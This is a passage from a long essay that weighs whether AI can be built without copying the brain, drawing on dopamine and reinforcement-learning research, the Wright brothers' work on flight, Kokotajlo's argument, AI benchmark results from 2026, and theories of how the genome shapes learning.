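- One that gives positive errors three times the weight settles at 7.5. A reward of 10 is then an error of 2.5, which counts as 7.5, and a reward of 0 is an error of −7.5, so the two cancel out.
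- One that gives negative errors three times the weight settles at 2.5.

A large set of such predictors, from pessimistic to optimistic, captures the whole range of possible rewards. This at least doubled performance in some systems. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) say in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that researchers are still studying why it works so well.

Because the method worked in software, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for it in the brain. They reanalysed recordings from a Harvard laboratory in which six mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, they found the amount at which the cell switched from firing less than normal to firing more. This "reversal point" shows how much water counts as expected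 for that cell.

Some cells had reversal points between the two smallest reward amounts and others between the two largest, whereas in the standard theory all the cells should have about the same reversal point. When a mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 cells fired significantly more than normal and 10 fired significantly less. Differences between mice can't explain this, because in the mouse with the most recorded cells, 6 of 16 fired more and 5 fired less. The variation wasn't just noise either, because reversal points from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (a correlation of 0.58).

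In a second experiment, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50% odour more as they did to the 90% odour, and 9 were significantly pessimistic, responding to it more as they did to the 10% odour. Chance alone would have produced about three such cells in total.

The theory also predicts that cells that react more strongly to good surprises have higher reversal points, like the predictor that settled at 7.5. Dabney and colleagues found this too. From each cell's reversal point and its balance between good and bad surprises, they reconstructed roughly how often the mice had received each amount of water. The same procedure failed on a simulation of ordinary temporal-difference learning.

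Earlier researchers had noticed that dopamine neurons vary, but they usually averaged the cells or attributed the variation to measurement error. One of the first studies of how these neurons respond to probability mentioned the variation only in a footnote. Again, researchers recognised a pattern in the brain after someone had written a program that produced it.

The recordings do not show that the mice use this information to make choices. Dabney and colleagues suggested testing this by activating only the optimistic or only the pessimistic cells and checking whether that changes what an animal learns to expect. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similar variety in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, where individual neurons also learned at different rates from good and bad surprises.

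This history counts against the general claim that improving a brain mechanism requires knowing evolution's tricks, because engineers made the original algorithm much better without knowing how evolution would have refined it. But if mice already have the same improvement, the engineers only matched what evolution had already produced. The case doesn't show that they could have gone further without knowing evolution's tricks.

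### Prediction errors or causes?

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses temporal-difference learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an animal instead looks back after each reward to work out what caused it. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining, either because it is a reward or because it seems to lead to one.

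The model learns how often the cue comes before a reward, and then converts this into how often a reward follows the cue:

chance of reward after the cue = chance that the cue came before a reward × (frequency of rewards ÷ frequency of cues)

If a tone comes before 90% of rewards, and tones are twice as common as rewards, then a reward follows 45% of tones. The two approaches often lead to the same expectations, which is why most earlier experiments could not tell them apart. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests that could, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, the region where they considered the evidence for prediction errors strongest. All eleven results favoured their model. Four of the tests were:

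| Experiment | What temporal-difference learning predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice receive sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average | The dopamine response to sugar shrinks slightly as they come to expect it | It grew |
| Mice learn that sugar follows a tone after a pause | The response moves back through the pause, from the sugar to the tone | The response to the tone grew, with no sign of movement through the pause |
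| The sugar stops coming after the tone | The response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | It lasted well after they had stopped licking |
| Two cues precede sugar, and a laser suppresses dopamine from the second cue until the sugar arrives | The mice don't learn to expect sugar | Every mouse learned |

The second test is for the errors in the middle column of the worked example. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported such a gradual backward shift earlier the same year, so the evidence on this point conflicts.

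The predictions in the table also depend on how an animal's brain divides up time, which Schultz and colleagues had to guess. Jeong and colleagues concede that a temporal-difference model with other assumptions about time might fit their results, but add that the theory can't be proved wrong if any such assumptions are allowed. That complaint is fair, so the theory's defenders need to state their assumptions before the experiment.

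### Fewer rewards, faster learning

Members of the same laboratory later found a pattern that is harder for the standard theory to explain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a quarter-second tone meant sugar water was coming. The groups differed in how long they waited between trials. Multiplying the wait by the number of trials gives a rough total training time:

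| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the wait between trials was ten minutes or less, the mice took about the same total time to learn however many trials they had, so removing nine out of ten trials did not slow their learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule. The rule failed when the wait was an hour, at which point the mice should have learned in 1.3 trials.

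Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, but at one-minute intervals, still learned slowly, so having few trials a day was not enough to speed up learning. When the researchers left out the sugar on half the trials, the mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94, so learning speed depends on the time between rewards, not between tones.

The look-back model predicts this pattern because it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives, and the size of each update depends on the time since the previous reward. The temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested did not produce the pattern. It came fairly close when they adjusted its learning rate by hand to match the time between rewards, but the theory does not explain why the rate should change that way.

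Another alternative comes from Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come, and that dopamine reflects this. Burke and colleagues' experiment, in which half the rewards were missing, is a problem for theories of this type because they predict that the number of rewards needed for learning stays the same.

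### A circuit that computes the error

Other recent evidence supports the standard theory. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes a loop between dopamine neurons and neurons in the striatum, a region that helps select actions. When the researchers stimulated the striatal neurons, the dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the signal, as expected if they subtract one prediction from the next.

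The circuit also seems to apply the discount factor, γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there is no reward. If the prediction stays at 1, the error is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and if it stays at 2, the error is −0.2. A steady prediction signal should therefore keep dopamine slightly below normal, and a stronger one should lower it further. Long trains of stimulation had this effect.

How animals unlearn a link is less settled. After a mouse has learned that a tone means sugar, extra sugar at other times weakens the link. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), Qian and colleagues found that the link weakens less if a different cue announces the extra sugar. They took this as evidence that mice predict forwards, because in the look-back model it should matter only that the tone did not precede the extra sugar. The 2026 paper replies that mice may treat the two cues as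 partly the same, so that most of the sugar still seems to follow a familiar cue. This would reconcile the finding with the look-back model, but researchers would have to show separately that the mice confuse the cues.

The findings on the circuit and on timing may both be right, because a circuit can subtract one prediction from the next even if something else determines how much an animal learns from each reward. In that case, temporal-difference learning would be an incomplete account of what dopamine does.

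### Learning over several timescales

A single discount factor suits some activities better than others. If a reward's value is multiplied by 0.5 for each second of delay, a reward ten seconds away is worth only 0.1% of its full value. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth 90%. The lower factor would suit an animal that has to time each note of a song, while the higher one would suit an animal that spends hours hunting.

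In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) simulated a learner made of many smaller learners, each discounting future rewards at its own rate. Together, they discounted rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting.

Fifteen years later, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reported something similar in rats. Dopamine in the lower part of the striatum reflected rewards over a long period, and this period shortened towards the upper outer part. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) offers a different explanation, that learned values fade at different speeds in different regions. Its model also includes separate pathways that learn either mainly from good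 surprises or mainly from bad ones, so it combines differences in timing with differences in optimism.

### What the programmer still has to supply

Anyone who knows the equation for the error can write temporal-difference learning in a few lines of code, and the program works without dopamine, neurons or the brain's unknown way of keeping time. If the building claim is right, this should be possible for a mechanism once people can state what it does. The dispute about dopamine doesn't weaken this example, because researchers can also run the look-back model as a program, but it leaves open which program, if either, describes the brain.

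The case gives less support to the idea that studying the brain will supply such statements. Researchers got this one from animals' behaviour and from engineering, then used it to interpret the recordings. The dopamine system is also unusually easy to study, because its neurons sit close together, most of them respond in broadly similar ways, and an experimenter can measure the reward in drops. The circuits behind planning or language may not divide into parts whose jobs are as easy to state.

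Even a perfect account of dopamine would leave out how the brain determines what counts as a reward, which a programmer would need to know. The learning algorithm takes the "reward now" term in its equation as given. A software designer chooses what to reward, but an animal's brain must already treat some things as good before this kind of learning can start. What counts as good also changes with the animal's needs. Schultz and colleagues point out that a learner with only a single error signal, and no information about the type of reward, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

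## Birds, aeroplanes and AI built without copying the brain

Programmers wrote temporal-difference learning without knowing anything about dopamine neurons. The history of flight suggests that people can build a whole machine this way. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew the first successful aeroplane in December 1903, when nobody could fully explain how birds fly.

### What the Wrights took from birds

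In 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution about his interest in flight. In the letter, which appears in *Information, Please*, he called birds "the most perfectly trained gymnasts in the world" and accepted that people might never equal them.

Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, balanced his gliders by shifting his body, and died after a fall. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an older engineer who built gliders, Wright (1900) explained that birds have a more powerful method. A buzzard tipped over by a gust twists the tip of one wing up and the other down, which rolls it level again. The Wright brothers gave their gliders wings that the pilot could twist in the same way. According to Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, Wilbur saw how to build them while idly twisting a cardboard box and chatting to a customer.

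He also noted in *Observations on Soaring* (1900) that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, struggle more in strong winds than hawks, which hold theirs level. Most earlier designers had used the V shape because it keeps a machine level in calm air, but the Wrights abandoned it.

It is unclear how much the Wright brothers learned from birds. Orville later said he could think of nothing original that they had learned from watching them. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, because you notice the important movements only once you know the trick. Neuroscientists similarly made sense of dopamine recordings only after somebody had written the algorithm that explained them.

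### What they had to work out for themselves

Designers at the time predicted a wing's lift with a formula, which NASA gives as:

lift = k × V² × A × c

Here V is the speed of the air in miles per hour and A is the wing's area in square feet. The number c depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is the force in pounds that a one-mile-per-hour wind exerts on a flat plate of one square foot. Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the Wrights began with 0.005, as Lilienthal had.

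The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. It barely lifted its own 100 pounds, even at a much steeper angle. The brothers calculated from their flights that the pressure coefficient, k, was about 0.0033, which is very close to the modern value. That correction reduces the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165. This was still far too high, so they also began to doubt Lilienthal's values for the lift coefficient, c.

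In autumn 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end and a balance inside to measure the forces on small model wings. NASA says they made between 100 and 200 models out of steel strips, tested them quickly, and then studied the best designs by changing one feature at a time. They found that Lilienthal's values were right for his own short, rounded wings but did not apply to long, narrow ones. By December they had the world's most detailed data on wings.

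The propeller took more theory. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recall hoping to borrow a theory from shipbuilders, who turned out to have only rules of thumb. The brothers decided to treat a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral. After months of argument about the forces on it, they calculated its shape from their wind-tunnel tables. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their rivals had managed.

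The propeller, which no bird has, is the clearest case of top-down design in this history, because the Wrights knew what it had to do and calculated a shape that would do it. Control took more trial and error. In 1904 the aeroplane still sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and Callander reports that the brothers solved their control problems only in 1905, when they let the pilot move the rudder and twist the wings separately.

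The Wrights needed to understand how wings work, but they didn't need to understand birds. This fits Byrnes's view that engineers can start from what a thing is for and ignore how evolution built it.

### What remained unexplained about birds

Some birds can stay up for hours without flapping. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a talk to engineers, Wilbur Wright (1901) said that what held them up was "not definitely known", though he was almost certain it was rising air.

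More than a year after the first powered flights, Wilbur Wright still did not know how much power a crow uses. His January 1905 letter to Chanute describes a way to find out. If a crow moves forward 12 feet with each wingbeat, and would sink one foot for every eight feet forward if it only glided, each beat has to raise it 18 inches. If its wing tips move up and down by less than about 22 inches, it must be using less power than any existing flying machine. Wilbur could not finish the calculation because he did not know a crow's wingspan. In an April 1905 letter to Chanute, he was still asking which side of a bird's wing the air presses on during the upstroke.

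Wilbur Wright saw little hope of making aeroplanes much more efficient, but said he would reconsider if it were proved that birds did much better. An evolved system can therefore help engineers by showing that an improvement is possible, even if they don't know how the animal achieves it. In the meantime, Wright expected most progress to come from better mechanical details and more skilful pilots, neither of which required knowledge of birds.

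### Why a complex brain is weak evidence

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history to answer the common argument that human-level AI must be far away because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. He replies that evolution tends to produce such designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work.

He asks the reader to imagine that human-level AI requires only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. Human brains would still look the way they do, for several reasons:

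- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would make birth even harder. Selection would favour specialised parts that achieve the same with less.
- A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more chances to be eaten, so selection would favour instincts over learning.
- Natural selection already tests millions of animals over millions of generations, so the search for clever refinements costs nothing extra.
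- An animal that learned everything from scratch might be very capable but have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may be there to shape what animals want.

The argument can be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a simple design would be enough. They are sure the brain would be complex if a simple design were not enough, and 95% sure it would be complex even if one were. Learning that the brain is complex should then lower their estimate only to 49%. If the 95% were instead 50%, their estimate should fall to 33%.

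The evolved tone detector supports the higher figure, since a clock and a counter could have done its job. But Kokotajlo's argument only removes a reason to think intelligence is hard to build, without showing that it is easy.

### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo also offers some evidence that flight became possible because of one simple quantity, the power-to-weight ratio of engines. He guessed, before seeing any data, that aeroplanes appeared soon after engines matched bird muscle on this measure. An assistant then collected figures for historical engines, and the first flights did come at about that time. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

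He lists several gaps in the data. Power or weight figures were missing for many engines, most of the steam figures included the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for muscle came from a single species of bird. Other sources suggest that the last gap is important:

| Source of power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | 27 |
| Lightest steam engines, 1901 | 160 |
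| Gas engines, 1901 | 110–130 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 110 |
| Samuel Langley's engine, 1903 | 670 |
| Pigeon flight muscle, three studies | 108, 207 and 273 |
| Quail flight muscle | about 400 |

The figures for 1886 and 1901 come from Chanute's introduction to Wilbur's talk, and those for the Wrights' engine come from *1903 Engine*, all converted from pounds and horsepower. *Small deviations in kinematics and body form dictate muscle performances* compares the pigeon studies, whose results differ by a factor of 2.5 even though the birds flew at similar speeds. The quail figure, from *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output*, is for the muscle that powers an explosive take-off and is the highest anyone has measured over a full contraction cycle.

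The Wrights' engine therefore produced as much power for its weight as pigeon muscle on the lowest estimate for the muscle, but well under half as much on the highest. Kokotajlo expected some such uncertainty and said it would hardly change the graph. He is roughly right, because steam engines became six times lighter for their power in the 15 years to 1901. At that rate, a 2.5-fold improvement would take about eight years, so his claim about the decade could still hold.

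Langley's engine is a bigger problem. Google Arts & Culture reports that the engine built for Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906. His aircraft failed on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew with an engine about a sixth as powerful for its weight. *Note 28* attributes the failure to the weak structure of Langley's aircraft.

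The Wrights did not think engines were holding them back either. Wilbur Wright told the engineers in 1901 that light enough engines already existed, and that a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Hobbs, an aircraft-engine designer who wrote a history of the Wrights' engines, agrees that the brothers saw control as the basic problem. According to NASA's *Engine Interactive*, many car makers could have built the engine the brothers wanted, but an order for one was too small to be worthwhile.

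Power was probably the limit on flight until the 1890s, and after that the limit was control. Kokotajlo argues that even without the Wrights, engines would eventually have become powerful enough for a crude design to fly. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight low down to keep it upright, but he later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not stabilise it. The Wrights had noticed the same mistake in earlier machines, which swung like pendulums. More power makes many problems easier, but building a working aircraft still required someone to understand balance.

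### Two conditions for a sound objection

Kokotajlo accepts that some feature of the brain could still be a real obstacle. Anyone who thinks so has to show two things:

1. The feature is probably necessary for the kind of AI in question.
2. People will not find it soon after they can train networks as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. They might find it by automated search, by ingenuity or by taking a hint from biology, and larger networks might make it easier to find.

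Flapping, soaring and a bird's low energy use all fail the first condition, since aeroplanes fly without them. Balance in gusty air meets the first condition, because a machine that cannot balance will crash, but it fails the second, because the Wrights went from their first glider to a practical aeroplane in five years. Kokotajlo's main example for AI is data efficiency. He thought it could support a sound objection but was not convinced that it did.

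The same conditions apply to evolution's tricks. The critic has to name a trick and explain why no substitute would work. Even a long list of things nobody understands about the brain does not show that engineers need to understand them.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Kokotajlo estimated that the largest neural network at the time he wrote was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Language models now do a great deal of expert work. One measure of this is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI runs. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

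The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best system scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a high-effort setting.

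Engineers copied about as little from the brain to build these models as the Wrights copied from birds. They used the general idea of a network of simple units whose connections change with experience, an idea that psychologists and computer scientists had developed partly as a model of the brain. The units are much simpler than neurons, and the brain probably does not adjust its connections by the same method.

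Nobody completely understands the brain, so engineers did not need complete understanding to build AI that can do mathematics and many kinds of paid work. This does not test the building claim, which is that complete understanding would be enough.

Language models are not examples of top-down design either, because their methods came from training and their makers can explain only a small part of those methods. In this respect they are more like the evolved tone detector than the Wrights' propeller.

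Language models also depend on brains in a way that aeroplanes do not depend on birds, because they learn from text that people wrote. Engineers have reproduced many human abilities without understanding the brain, but they have not shown that they could do so without a vast record of what brains produce.

The best AI systems solved about one in twenty Tier 4 problems in July 2025 and nearly all of the revised set in September 2026, and nobody had to work out how evolution would have produced a better mathematician. People can therefore build machines that outperform most people at a difficult task without knowing evolution's tricks. This does not directly test the improvement claim, which is about refining a program of the brain's own intelligence, because these models are not such programs.

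### Where flight and intelligence differ

One objection to the analogy is that flight has a simple measure of success. A machine either stays up or falls, and a balance can measure its lift in pounds. Intelligence may have no such measure, in which case engineers could improve one score for years and miss something important. Current models show some sign of this. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement lists a score of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, although the model solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's revised Tier 4.

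Flight was not quite as simple as the objection suggests. One of the Wrights' glides in 1901 covered more than 300 feet and looked very successful to onlookers, but the pilot had needed the rudder's full force to avoid a crash. Distance was a poor measure of control, and the brothers found the fault because they also watched how the glider handled. AI developers can likewise use many tests, though they may not know which ones they are missing.

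Flight may also be an easier problem. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once. This was a better reason to doubt the analogy in 2021 than it is now that AI does so much expert work. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging example than flight. People knew that it powers stars, yet decades of research had not produced a fusion power station when Kokotajlo wrote. He called flight weak evidence and wanted someone to study many cases in which engineers tried to match something in nature.

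The most important difference for the building claim is what counts as success. Aeroplanes carry heavy loads at great speed, but they do not flap, heal their own wings or take off from a branch. That hardly matters to an airline, which only wants transport. A company that wants mathematics or software can care just as little about what else its models lack. But the building claim covers all of the brain's intelligence, so someone trying to program it could not omit the difficult parts. Some of those parts may be like the crow's wingbeat, which the Wrights could leave unexplained only because they used a propeller.

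## Learning from little data and what the genome may supply

People learn from far less data than AI models do, and nobody can fully explain how. Kokotajlo thought this data efficiency might be a feature of the brain that engineers could not easily do without. Data efficiency is also the leading candidate for an evolutionary trick.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates how much more text language models learn from than people do. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

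### What the comparison leaves out

Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel thinks counting all this would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still well short of a model's. Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large collection of training text contains. The estimates differ so much partly because most of what the eyes send is repetition, and there is no agreed way to discount it.

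The amount of sensory data may not matter much. Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, adds that they may do worse at language tasks but are often normal at solving unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that a child does not need all that visual data. But a blind child still handles objects and moves among them, so the evidence doesn't show that a child could manage on words alone.

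Children can also choose what to learn about, by exploring and asking questions, while a language model's main phase of training uses whatever data its developers supply. Gwern notes that well-chosen data could in theory account for the entire gap, but finds children's actual choices unimpressive.

The totals also don't measure how much each learner gets from the data. A language model learns dozens of languages, several professions and much computer code, which no person does in a lifetime. Data per skill would be a fairer measure, but skills are hard to separate and count.

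### Why the genome can't hold the finished wiring

Another possibility is that people start with a large advantage, because evolution has already done much of the learning and stored the results in their genes. In that case a child's 200 million words would be only the last stage of a very long training run. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much the genes could store:

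1. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits. That is 0.75 gigabytes, or roughly an hour of streaming video.
2. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses in all.
3. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 yes-or-no choices, so recording where a synapse leads takes 37 bits.
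4. Recording this for every synapse would take 3.7 quadrillion bits, or about 460 terabytes. This is around 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The true shortage is worse, because this list leaves out the strength of each synapse and because the genome also has to build the rest of the body. Small nervous systems don't have this problem. According to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, and a table of all possible connections among its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000 bits.

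The human genome must therefore contain rules for building and teaching a brain rather than the finished wiring. Such rules can be very short, as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. By this calculation, people can inherit only a limited amount of detailed knowledge, but a few inherited rules could still greatly affect how well they learn.

This is encouraging for the building claim. If everything innate about the brain comes from less than a gigabyte of instructions, a programmer would not have to write out 100 trillion connections. But the genome only works inside a living cell. Its letters specify proteins, whose effects depend on chemistry and on neighbouring cells, so the rules written out in a form a programmer could use might be much longer than the genome.

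### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that animals do so well soon after birth more because their brains come with useful structure than because they have a brilliant way of learning. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) gives the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea.

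Selection favours innate skill when all else is equal. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning helps when the surroundings vary. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to find out where the local trees are.

Innate structure and learning also work together. The first time rat pups leave the nest, they already form place cells, neurons that each become active in a particular spot. The tendency to form them is innate, but the map they make depends on where the rat goes.

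Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A genome that can't record individual connections can only pass on general wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. For instance, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, so the same rules may produce both. A larger human genome seems to have been possible, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours.

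On this view, training a neural network from scratch does the work of both evolution and childhood, so comparing its data with a child's alone is misleading. Zador also argued that only a machine structured like the brain could match human abilities. Language models that do expert work are evidence against that, at least for work done on a computer.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

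Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a few rules could produce a network that works without any training. They used two artificial networks. A large one did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a small one played the part of the genome. They gave every neuron in the large network a label made of ones and zeros. The genome network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. The procedure was:

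1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the genome network to reproduce the large network's connection strengths as well as it can.
3. Rebuild the large network from the genome network's answers, which loses some detail.
4. Repeat. For the digits, they did this 500 times.

The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, 322 times as many as the 1,973 in one of the genome networks. The table shows how well the rebuilt networks did before any further training. Guessing would score 10%.

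| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Video games allowed even more compression. In BeamRider, where the player shoots enemy ships, a network played almost perfectly from the start, even though the genome that produced it was about 3,500 times smaller than the network itself.

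Compression sometimes improved what the network learned. In one task, networks controlled a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for moving forward. Ordinary networks often learned odd solutions, such as sliding the cheetah along on its back, while networks from compressed genomes made it run normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50% stronger, the networks from compressed genomes adapted faster, because the ordinary ones first had to unlearn their odd solutions.

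The experiment shows that a lot of innate ability can fit into a small genome. It is weaker evidence about data efficiency. On the photographs, the rebuilt networks started at a higher level but improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. A genome trained on photographs cut the training needed for house numbers from about 20 passes through the images to one, but copying all the original connections helped just as much.

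The model also differs from biology in that what each large network learned went back into its genome, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Compression of a few thousand-fold is still far short of the 600,000-fold that the human brain would need.

The digit genome also shows that a short description isn't necessarily an explanation. Its 1,973 numbers produce a much better digit recogniser than those GPT-6 Astra designed without training, but the numbers are no easier to read as rules than the weights of any other network.

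### A teacher inside the brain

Byrnes proposes that much of what the genome supplies is a way of teaching the brain. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone sets out this theory in Asterisk. It divides the brain into two parts:

- **The learning part** includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world from experience.
- **The steering part** is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is largely hardwired, and it supplies the reward functions, the rules that decide which outcomes count as good or bad for the learning part.

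Temporal-difference learning takes rewards as given, and the steering part of the brain would supply them. The steering part has its own simple senses. For example, a structure called the superior colliculus reacts to movement, threats and face-like shapes before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

One difficulty is that many things people care about are learned concepts. Someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but evolution can't have hardwired the idea of a scientist. The genome also can't specify which neurons will represent that idea, since they differ from person to person. To solve this, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering part from activity in the learning part.

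Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal that a fight is only play. It could become attached to a learned concept as follows:

1. **The innate rule.** A circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe. A baby laughs when its father tickles it.
2. **The learned patterns.** Meanwhile, the baby's cortex has developed some neurons that respond to the father's playful grin and others that respond to the wallpaper.
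3. **The link.** The assessor for laughter receives signals from both groups. The grin usually comes just before tickling, so its connections grow stronger. The wallpaper is there all the time and predicts nothing, so its connections weaken.
4. **The extension.** The grin alone can now set off laughter. As the child learns about teasing and jokes, the assessor can attach the same reaction to these too.

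The hypothalamus never has to know what a joke is. It only has to react to tickling, and learning does the rest.

An innate hint of this kind could also save a lot of data. Marblestone describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that starts with a simple cue, one object setting another in motion. The model learns to recognise hands by treating the mover as a probable hand. It then learns to tell where a person is looking by assuming that people tend to look towards hands. A child who can tell where adults are looking can learn from what they pay attention to.

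### Evidence for the steering part

Researchers have found brain circuits for laughter in tickled rats, and circuits in the hypothalamus of mice that make isolation unpleasant and company attractive. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. But these regions also control hormones, body temperature and sleep, and might need many cell types for those jobs alone.

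Songbirds are better evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note is closer to or further from the memorised song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. This shows that a brain can calculate rewards from learned material, as the theory requires, but not that it uses Thought Assessors.

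Byrnes expects to find most of the assessors in and around the striatum. Researchers could test the theory by looking there for cells whose activity predicts one innate reaction, such as a flinch, and then triggering that reaction artificially after a harmless sound. If the theory is right, the cells should start responding to the sound, but they should never learn what predicts a flinch if the flinch circuit is disabled from birth. Marblestone thinks testing the whole theory would take several years and very large brain-mapping projects.

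It is also unclear how much of people's data efficiency the steering part explains. According to Patel, Marblestone thinks the reward functions and similar training signals that evolution found are more important than the settings it found for the learning process. Byrnes puts more weight on the learning algorithm. The difference matters to a programmer because Byrnes expects the learning algorithm to be much easier to work out than the instincts. Engineers could supply their own reward functions, but a machine with different rewards would develop different knowledge and goals.

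### The 2026 dispute

Patel argues that the gap between how much data people and models need is real, and that neither evolution nor the size of the brain accounts for it. The human genome is too small to contain anything equivalent to the trained weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Evolution also doesn't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

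Patel's reply about size is mathematical. Larger models need less data, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while he puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D* roughly like this:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

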